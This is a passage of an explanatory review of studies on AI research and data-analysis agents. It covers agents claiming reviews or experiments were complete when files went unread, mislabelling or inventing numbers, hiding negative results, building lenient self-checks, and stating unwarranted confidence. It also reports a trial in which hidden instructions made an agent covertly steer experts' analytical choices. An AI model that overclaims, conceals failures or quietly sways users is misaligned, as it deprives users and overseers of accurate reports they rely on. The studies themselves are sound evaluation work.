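Many of the mismatches are less serious than the word "integrity" suggests. In one paper, the agent wrote that it had trained a model for 400 rounds when the logs recorded 320. In another, it reported ten repeats of an experiment after running nine. Agents failed 52 per cent of the checks on whether the paper matched the code, but only 1 per cent of the checks on typed-in results.

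Six of the 53 unsupported numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues identified didn't appear in the agents' result files. The other 47 did, but the agents mislabelled them. For example, they reported a standard deviation as an average error, gave the older method's score as the new method's, and presented the result of one run as the average of three.

Some of the 47 numbers that matched a value in the agents' files probably have no real source. One agent reported that its method needed 1.57 times as many operations, but the only matching value in its files was the 1.57 seconds that one step took. This match looks like a coincidence, so the share of numbers with no real source may be higher than six in 53.

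A paper can also have sound headline figures but a much weaker body. Only two or three of the points the judge checked in each paper concerned the source of a number, and Claude Opus 5.5 did well on these. But the automatic checker that Alfaqeeh and colleagues built could trace only 14 per cent of all the numbers in Claude Opus 5.5's papers, compared with 76 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. The checker misses many numbers that do have a source, but it does so about equally often for different agents. When the researchers read 14 of the untraced numbers from Claude Opus 5.5, they found that some had a source, while the agent had worked out others as it wrote and never saved them.

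### Claims of work that wasn't done

It is much easier to check whether an agent opened a file than whether a research paper matches its code. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review folders of files, for example to check a payments program before its release or to review a set of mathematical proofs. In the prompt, they also asked the agent to report how it had scoped the review. Every folder was small enough for the model to read in full.

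The researchers counted a file as read if the agent's commands returned at least one line found only in that file. Even by this generous standard, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9 per cent of 1,140 runs. A judge model then compared the final report with the list of unread files:

| What the agent reported | Runs | Share of incomplete reviews |
|---|---|---|
| It had read everything | 409 | 53% |
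| Nothing about the gap | 213 | 28% |
| The review was incomplete | 152 | 20% |

Agents read something from every file in the remaining 366 runs. If they claimed a complete review in all of those runs, the claim was true in 366 of 775 cases (47 per cent), so users could learn very little from it.

Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58 per cent of them, compared with 32 per cent for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted that they had not reviewed everything missed 77 per cent, but their users knew that the review was unfinished.

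These rates probably overstate how often this happens in everyday work. Smyth and colleagues tested only five kinds of review, none involving data analysis, and made them demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. But the same thing could easily happen at the shop if the orders came in 12 monthly files. An agent that opened nine of them and reported the total as the year's revenue would give a figure far too low. Since the measurement relies only on recorded commands and their output, a harness could attach a list of unopened files to every report.

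Delegating part of the work doesn't solve the problem. When Smyth and colleagues required agents to use subagents, the agents opened more of the files, but they didn't disclose the omissions in 83 to 100 per cent of the reviews that remained incomplete, depending on the model. The main agent may repeat a subagent's false claim. Anthropic acknowledges this risk in the system card for Claude Opus 5, its report on the model's behaviour and safety.

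Developers have started to track false reports themselves. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's system cards for its Claude 5 models include scores for false claims of completion, and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists overclaiming success among the misbehaviour seen in coding work, though they quote no rates from either company. They also report that when OpenAI's earlier model o3 made false claims about its own actions, OpenAI blamed graders that had rewarded attempts for looking successful. OpenAI then trained the model on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still claimed a complete review in 48 per cent of their incomplete runs and did not disclose the gap in another 45 per cent.

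An agent can also make a false claim because its own check is faulty. In one run that Lee and colleagues inspected, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four methods at two settings each, but its script scheduled only one setting per method. The agent then built a completion check from the script's list instead of the plan. The check showed that 41 of 41 experiments had finished, and the agent kept relying on it, although four planned experiments had never started. Lee and colleagues found overly lenient checks in 58 of the 64 runs they inspected.

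Coding agents make similar claims about software tests. In *AgentLens* (2026), at least ten of 32 reviews of coding agents found problems with verification. Some agents stated that every check had passed when some had failed or the necessary tools were missing, while others ran fewer tests than the user had asked for. In *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* (2026), Bouzenia, Cadar and Pradel had agents install a program that looks for faults in code and run it on a real project. Agents sometimes declared success once the program could print its version number, before it had analysed anything. The success rates that agents reported were consistently higher than the rates after a manual check.

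One agent in that test made the opposite mistake. It had completed the analysis and correctly reported three warnings, but it treated the run as a failure because of an outdated status message.

### Failures and bad results left out

Leaving something out is harder to detect than a false statement, because the report may contain nothing to check. Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, looked for omissions in 800 runs. They took 100 research problems, mostly from recent papers, withheld the published answers and gave each problem to eight combinations of model and harness. The agents had to carry out the whole study, from choosing a hypothesis to reviewing their own report. An AI judge then read the code, logs, data and reports and looked for 45 kinds of failure. These are some that concern the report:

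| Failure | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The agent found a serious flaw but left its conclusion unchanged | 82.5% |
| It overstated its results and concealed negative ones | 78.1% |
| Its code differed from the method it described | 72.1% |
| It omitted an important limitation | 62.2% |
| It made a claim that no run supported | 60.5% |

In one run, an agent forecasting the energy needed to heat and cool buildings worked out that the simple model it was using for comparison was broken. Changing one line would have fixed the model, but the agent left it broken and opened the abstract with a claim that depended on it.

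The rates are somewhat uncertain. Human experts also labelled 50 of the runs. They confirmed 85 per cent of the failures the judge reported, and the judge found 81 per cent of those the experts reported. Fei and colleagues are less confident in the labels that require judging an agent's reasoning, including those behind the 82.5 per cent figure. The judge found about 16 kinds of failure per run on average, so many of them may be minor. Nobody has applied the same list to papers by human researchers, who also leave out disappointing results.

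Made-up results were less common and varied far more between models. The judge found them in 3 of 100 runs for Claude Opus 4.8, 3 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 36 for Qwen3.7-max. Unsupported claims occurred at nearly the same rate for all eight combinations, and Fei and colleagues conclude that stronger models are unlikely to remove them. The results from Lee and colleagues suggest otherwise. In their study, Claude Opus 4.8, one of the strongest models that Fei and colleagues tested, failed the integrity check on all 15 of its papers, while the newer GPT-6 Astra passed on 11. The two studies used different tasks and judges, but such a large gap between two models on the same 15 tasks is unlikely to be due to chance.

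Sometimes the harness hides the failure. Wang and colleagues scanned 58 failed runs of one multi-agent system and found that in 26 of them the model provider's content filter had stopped the agent in charge. In 25 of these, the harness then printed a "final answer" that no agent had written. Someone who saw only that answer would think the agents had produced it.

### More confidence than the evidence supports

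An agent can report every number correctly and still be far too sure of what they mean. *Plausible but Wrong* (Rawat and Flek, 2026) tested CMBAgent, a system of cooperating agents for astronomy, on 18 tasks. Fourteen asked for a calculation with a standard cosmology program. Without the program's documentation, the agent set up the inputs reasonably well but got the wrong curve in about 47 per cent of attempts, with no error message. The documentation raised its average score from 0.15 to 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. The underlying model was GPT-4o-mini, which is now very old, so current agents should do better on such calculations.

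The other four tasks were small research projects, with up to five runs each, and they gave more evidence of how agents report uncertainty. In one, the agent used the brightness of exploding stars to estimate how much of the universe is dark energy and how fast the universe is expanding. All four completed runs got the amount of dark energy right. These data alone can't determine the expansion rate, because a faster expansion has the same effect on the measurements as a different true brightness of the stars. The agent's estimate of the rate mostly reflected the range of values it had chosen to allow, from 50 to 90, but the agent reported it as a measurement.

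Rawat and Flek write that the agent added this second quantity on its own initiative, but the prompt printed in their appendix includes a request for it. The agent's fault was therefore to answer an unanswerable question without a warning, much as other agents did when they had to choose between two columns with the same name.

In another project, five runs gave estimates of the mass of dark matter around a galaxy that differed by a factor of about 800. No single run could have revealed that spread, but in three of the five the agent also reported a physically implausible value for how concentrated the dark matter is. It could have noticed that value, but it added no caution in any of them. In a third project, four of the five runs produced no usable output and no explanation. The fifth gave a result about 3 per cent above the published one, without a warning. Rawat and Flek count that as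 a failure too, which seems harsh, because an agent that doesn't know the published value has little reason to suspect such a small difference.

Asking agents how confident they are would help only partly. Agents did state lower confidence after a warning about a faulty count. But on general tasks, newer models are no better than older ones at giving higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones, and on shuffled data, an agent's estimates of how well conclusions would hold up were close to useless.

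Agents can also be overconfident about a result that shows no significant effect. Suppose the shop tests its voucher on 40 customers and finds no significant difference in spending. The voucher may do nothing, or the test may have been too small to detect its effect. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) summarises a large experiment in which agents wrote research papers. In 68 per cent of the 552 abstracts that reported a result like this, the agents took it as proof that there was no effect.

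### When agents correct their own claims

The same experiment provides the best evidence that agents can report honestly. Over 12 weeks, 936 agents from 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies, mostly about small language models, and posted them on a shared server. Before publishing, 20 of the 62 agents in the first laboratory openly corrected claims they had made, with 32 corrections in total. Other agents recomputed headline results from the saved files and reproduced every one they tested. Only 22.6 per cent of the studies reported support for their main hypothesis, so the agents evidently didn't hide all their disappointing results.

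The experiment's organisation may explain much of the difference from the studies above. Negative results earned the same credit as positive ones, which removed one reason to conceal them. A shared ledger linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the files they came from, and agents knew that others could rerun their code. In one case, an agent acting as a journal editor found flaws in the code behind three submissions and warned the other authors. Within two minutes, another agent had audited its own submission, found that the answers had leaked into the test and withdrawn it. Without the leak, its accuracy fell from 91.7 to 64.6 per cent and was no longer significant.

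The agents' own journal flagged overclaiming in about three quarters of its submissions. Two Gemini models compared 202 of the studies with papers by people and rated the agents' claims about two points higher out of ten for how well they matched the evidence. But the agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which used a structured procedure for replicating results. The models read only the text, so they couldn't have noticed claims that contradicted the logs.

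Reviewers in the experiment who read only the text had the same problem. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 papers known to have one, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, which openly disclosed the limitation. According to Maier, the editor concluded that such reviewers "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one". Another editor therefore turned 276 of the reviewers' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the original data. Of the 156 criticisms that the reviewers had called major, 77 overturned the paper's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 they had called minor.

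## Use at work and what users catch

The harm that wrong figures do at work depends on how many people use data analysis agents, which tasks they give the agents, and how well they check the results.

### How many people use data analysis agents

Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports a survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists from February and March 2026. While 81 per cent had tried AI in their research, only 20 per cent used a coding agent more than once a week. The share was 39 per cent among economists and 25 per cent among political scientists, but 6 per cent or less in public health, education and communication. Of the agent users, 97 per cent had AI write code for them.

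The 20 per cent could be too high or too low. Anthropic recruited people for a study that offered access to a paid Claude account, which probably attracted researchers already curious about AI. But the survey counted only command-line tools, so it missed anyone who used an agent through a desktop app. It is also nine months old. Gunsilius and colleagues cite an estimate that yearly spending on AI coding tools reached $34 billion by September 2026, up from about $4.4 billion in 2025, although much of that presumably pays for software development. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analysed 207,000 research sessions.

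Companies widely use agents on their own data. According to Ma and colleagues, Uber's QueryGPT handles more than 1.2 million queries a month, and OpenAI has thousands of employees using its data agent. These counts don't measure accuracy. If 1 per cent of QueryGPT's answers were wrong and nobody noticed, users would get more than 12,000 wrong answers a month.

Users mostly decide what to do and leave the agent to decide how. In Claude Code sessions that Anthropic analysed, users made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions but 20 per cent of the execution decisions, such as what code to write and which commands to run.

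Some organisations have tested agents before relying on them. The policy research firm Mathematica gave several models 35 tasks using data from a large US household survey. Nigenda, Dotter and Burns (2026), in *Trusting your LLM*, report that models able to run code got 75 to 92 per cent of the descriptive tasks right, but did worse when variables were badly labelled. The British innovation charity Nesta has given all its staff access to Claude Code, but found that agents often make confident decisions that users don't see, and that too many of these are wrong. Its data team therefore uses agents mainly to build software and for clearly defined problems.

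### Incidents in a running system

Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, documents failures in a personal assistant in daily use, which Wu built and runs. It has about 40 scheduled jobs that collect notes and papers, summarise them and send the results by chat. Between 9 April and 2 June 2026, Wu recorded 22 incidents in which something failed while every automatic indicator looked normal. The assistant isn't a data analysis agent, but its models, like those in data analysis agents, depend on the text the surrounding software gives them.

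In one incident, an error page became a false news analysis:

1. A nightly job asked a model to extract the main points from about 290 notes, a batch at a time.
2. A malformed character in one text cut a request short, and the receiving program answered with an error message, "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON".
3. The script printed its error messages to the same channel as its results, so it saved the errors as if they were extracted points.
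4. A second model, which had to find common themes in the saved text, wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis".
5. The system sent this to the user as a routine digest.

There was no such crisis. The most important repair was a few characters of code that sent error messages to a separate channel. Something similar could happen in data analysis if a failed download left an error page where the agent expected a data file.

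In another case, a script identified the parts of a model's answer by line number. When the model left out a line, everything after it moved up one place, and users received messages with the wrong text in the title. In a third case, a weekly review failed, and the script filled the gap with leftover headings and recorded that the model had run normally. The result looked plausible enough that nobody noticed the problem for weeks.

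Only four of the 22 incidents involved invented content. Most of the others were ordinary software faults, such as a new job that nobody had added to the schedule. The failures went unnoticed for 13 hours to 60 days.

A person reading the output found about 70 per cent of the incidents, although the system had 4,286 software tests and 827 other automatic checks. For months, 67 of those checks had been running empty code, so they always passed. Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents and found that the checks in place at the time could not have fully prevented any of them. Checks that Wu added afterwards would at least partly block a repeat of 13 of them.

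The 70 per cent is the share of recorded incidents that the user discovered, not the share of all errors that users catch. Wu left out failures that the tests caught, and could not include any that nobody had noticed. Suppose the system had 100 silent failures, of which the user noticed 15, something else exposed seven, and 78 went unnoticed. The record would contain 22 incidents, and the user would have discovered 68 per cent of them but only 15 per cent of all the failures.

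The incidents can't be used to calculate an error rate either, because Wu doesn't compare them with the number of correct digests. They also come from a single system, and Wu classified them with help from Claude, without an independent reader. They are useful mainly for showing how failures happen. Collections of incidents also tend to miss the most harmful errors, because nobody records a wrong figure that enters a budget or a published paper unnoticed.

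### When the agent favours one option

An agent can also influence an analysis without making an error. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) questions the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the important decisions themselves. The company tested this in a randomised trial with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what a policy or programme changes. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, describes the results.

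Each participant used Claude Code to analyse data from a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised an advice service for farms. Participants had to recommend either extending the service to all farms or ending it. They faced four analytical decisions, each with two defensible options. For example, they could measure productivity as crop yield per hectare or per dollar of operating costs. They could also compare farms with and without the advice while adjusting for other differences, or compare how much each group had changed over time (Turner, 2026, *AI advice and expert judgment*).

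For each of these decisions, and for the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. Hidden instructions told the agent which option that was. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German news report, the instructions also told it to be honest, not to distort the data, and to change its mind if the data clearly supported the other option. Participants did not know that the agent had an assigned preference.

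Participants chose the agent's option in 86 per cent of the analytical decisions. A coin flip determined which option the agent favoured, so without its influence they would have matched it about half the time. Participants who had taken a side before hearing the agent's view were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent disagreed with them than if it agreed.

The effect on the final recommendation was less clear. The agent's preference shifted it by 17 percentage points, but this could be due to chance (p = 0.069). The analytical decisions may have mattered more. The researchers could predict 82 per cent of the recommendations just from which options the agent had favoured in those four decisions, compared with 61 per cent from always guessing the more common recommendation. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the 86 per cent figure.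 Still, the choice of measure could plausibly affect the recommendation, as it affected the agents' conclusions in the trading study.

When asked to justify their choices, 77 per cent of participants repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Participants remembered most of their decisions correctly, so forgetting what they chose doesn't explain these answers.

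The trial measured whether participants deferred to the agent on judgment calls where both options were defensible, so following the agent was not a mistake. The result therefore doesn't mean that experts would accept 86 per cent of an agent's errors.

Working with the agent may have prevented many errors. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, states that 55 per cent of analyses done without the agent had serious flaws in the method or code, compared with 6 per cent of those done with it. The median time fell from 90 to 65 minutes with the agent. An analyst could reasonably accept some of the agent's influence on open choices in exchange for far fewer serious flaws, but should then tell readers where those choices came from.

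The agent in the trial had instructions to argue for one side, so an ordinary agent might influence its users less. But coin flips decided which side it argued for, which spread its influence evenly between the options. In normal use, everyone with the same model may get the same advice, much as nearly all the Codex agents in the trading study measured volume the same way. Several teams could then agree because they used the same agent, and their readers would take the agreement as independent confirmation.

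The trial was small and used a fictional case, and Anthropic was studying its own product. KIberblick notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. This only slightly weakens the 86 per cent result, because a small change in the analysis could not have moved it that far from 50. The researchers suggest that agents present the best case for both options, or ask for the user's view before giving their own.

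### Whether users notice errors

In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) showed ten marketing and sales professionals eight analyses of a fictional television company's sales. None of the participants had worked as a programmer or data scientist. They saw a plain-language description of the method and results, but not the code.

The study's conditions should have made errors easier to find than they would be at work. Each task came with a highlighted warning that the AI often made mistakes. Participants first had to restate the method in their own words, and the three who did best earned a bonus. Virk and Liu also corrected the descriptions by hand to match the code.

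Participants still missed many serious flaws, including some that nobody noticed. Most missed that an analysis meant to explain sudden peaks in sales left out holidays, although anyone in marketing knows that holidays affect sales. No participant objected to another analysis, meant to find ways to increase sales, that only considered staying within past levels and not, for example, spending more on advertising than before.

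People noticed faulty reasoning more often than omissions. This is bad for the shop, because a report of $53,000 in revenue would probably not mention repeated customers, and the manager would have to think of the problem unprompted.

Virk and Liu then tried two other layouts with 18 new participants. One broke the description into separate steps, and the other also listed two alternatives for each step. The clearest difference was on a question about the best price between $800 and $1,200, for which the AI had tested only $1,000:

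| What participants saw | Noticed that the AI had tested only one price |
|---|---|
| Ordinary paragraphs | 5 of 10 |
| Separate steps | 8 of 9 |
| Separate steps with alternatives | 4 of 9 |

On four of the eight tasks, participants who saw alternatives found the most flaws, but on three others they found fewer than those who saw only the steps. The groups were small, so the differences could be due to chance. Some participants found the alternatives too technical. Breaking an analysis into steps seems to help people catch obvious flaws, but a marketing manager who sees the steps still won't catch errors reliably.

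Experts may check an agent's work more carefully, but that takes time. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals thought aloud while using an agent to complete a data science test that a major US company gives to job applicants. Participants who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to give invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the problem into parts and examined the agent's output, even when this meant finishing less.

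The participants chose how much to delegate, so those who delegated most may have been less able to solve the problems themselves. The result is also consistent with the fall in serious flaws that IT之家 reports. That fall came from comparing specialists' work with and without an agent, whereas everyone taking the job test had an agent and their expertise varied.

### What people inspect and which displays help

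People tend to check the parts of an analysis that they understand. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026) summarises an earlier study in which 22 analysts could look at code, explanations, charts and data tables. Those comfortable with code read it, while others preferred the explanations or went back to the original data when they couldn't tell where a result came from. Analysts also used the tables to check the procedure, not just the final result. At the shop, someone who can't read Python could still notice that the same order number appears twice in the joined table.

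The same paper also cites research in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation, whether or not it was correct. In other research it cites, people gave more weight to wrong AI estimates that matched their own initial errors. A manager who already expected revenue of about $53,000 would probably be less likely to question the figure.

Law, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, tested a display that explains one number at a time. In one example, a chatbot looked at how South African visitors used a shopping website on their phones and reported that 31.3 per cent of users left between putting an item in the cart and starting to pay.

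The 31.3 per cent is a share of all these visitors, since the code shows that 67.3 per cent of them filled a cart and 36 per cent started to pay. A reader could easily take it as a share of those who filled a cart, but about 47 per cent of that group left before starting to pay (31.3 / 67.3). Someone deciding whether to redesign the payment page needs to know which of the two percentages they have.

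In the new display, the user points at a number and sees the steps behind it, including which visitors the system counted and what it subtracted. In two online experiments with 90 people each, Law and colleagues compared this display with showing the code and with showing no explanation. When every claim was correct, people who saw the steps rated the claims as more accurate than people who saw no explanation. In the second experiment, some claims contained planted errors, and people who saw the steps rated these claims as less accurate than either other group did.

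The display therefore seems to do more than make everything look trustworthy, but the experiments measured how accurate people thought the claims were, not whether they would correct an error or refuse to use a number. The display also depends on a fixed set of nine operations that the system can record reliably. An agent that writes its own Python code would need another way to produce the list of steps, and a mistake in that list could hide a mistake in the code.

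For the shop, the steps would need to include the row counts, because "join orders to customers, then add up the amounts" sounds correct without them.

*Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, published in November 2026 by the non-profit AI research institute Ai2, reports interviews with 17 researchers in the natural, applied and social sciences. Several said they check AI answers against the original publications instead of relying on summaries. Ai2 concludes from the interviews that researchers may also need to know whether an agent followed the requested method, what it left out and which files it opened. Ai2 adds that for data analysis, they need to know whether someone else can reproduce the result.

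Seventeen people from one institute's network can't represent scientists in general, and people close to a deadline may not check what they say they want to check. Some of their requirements are easy to meet, such as a list of the files the agent opened or a script that others can rerun. Judging whether the method suits the question takes more work and some knowledge of the field.
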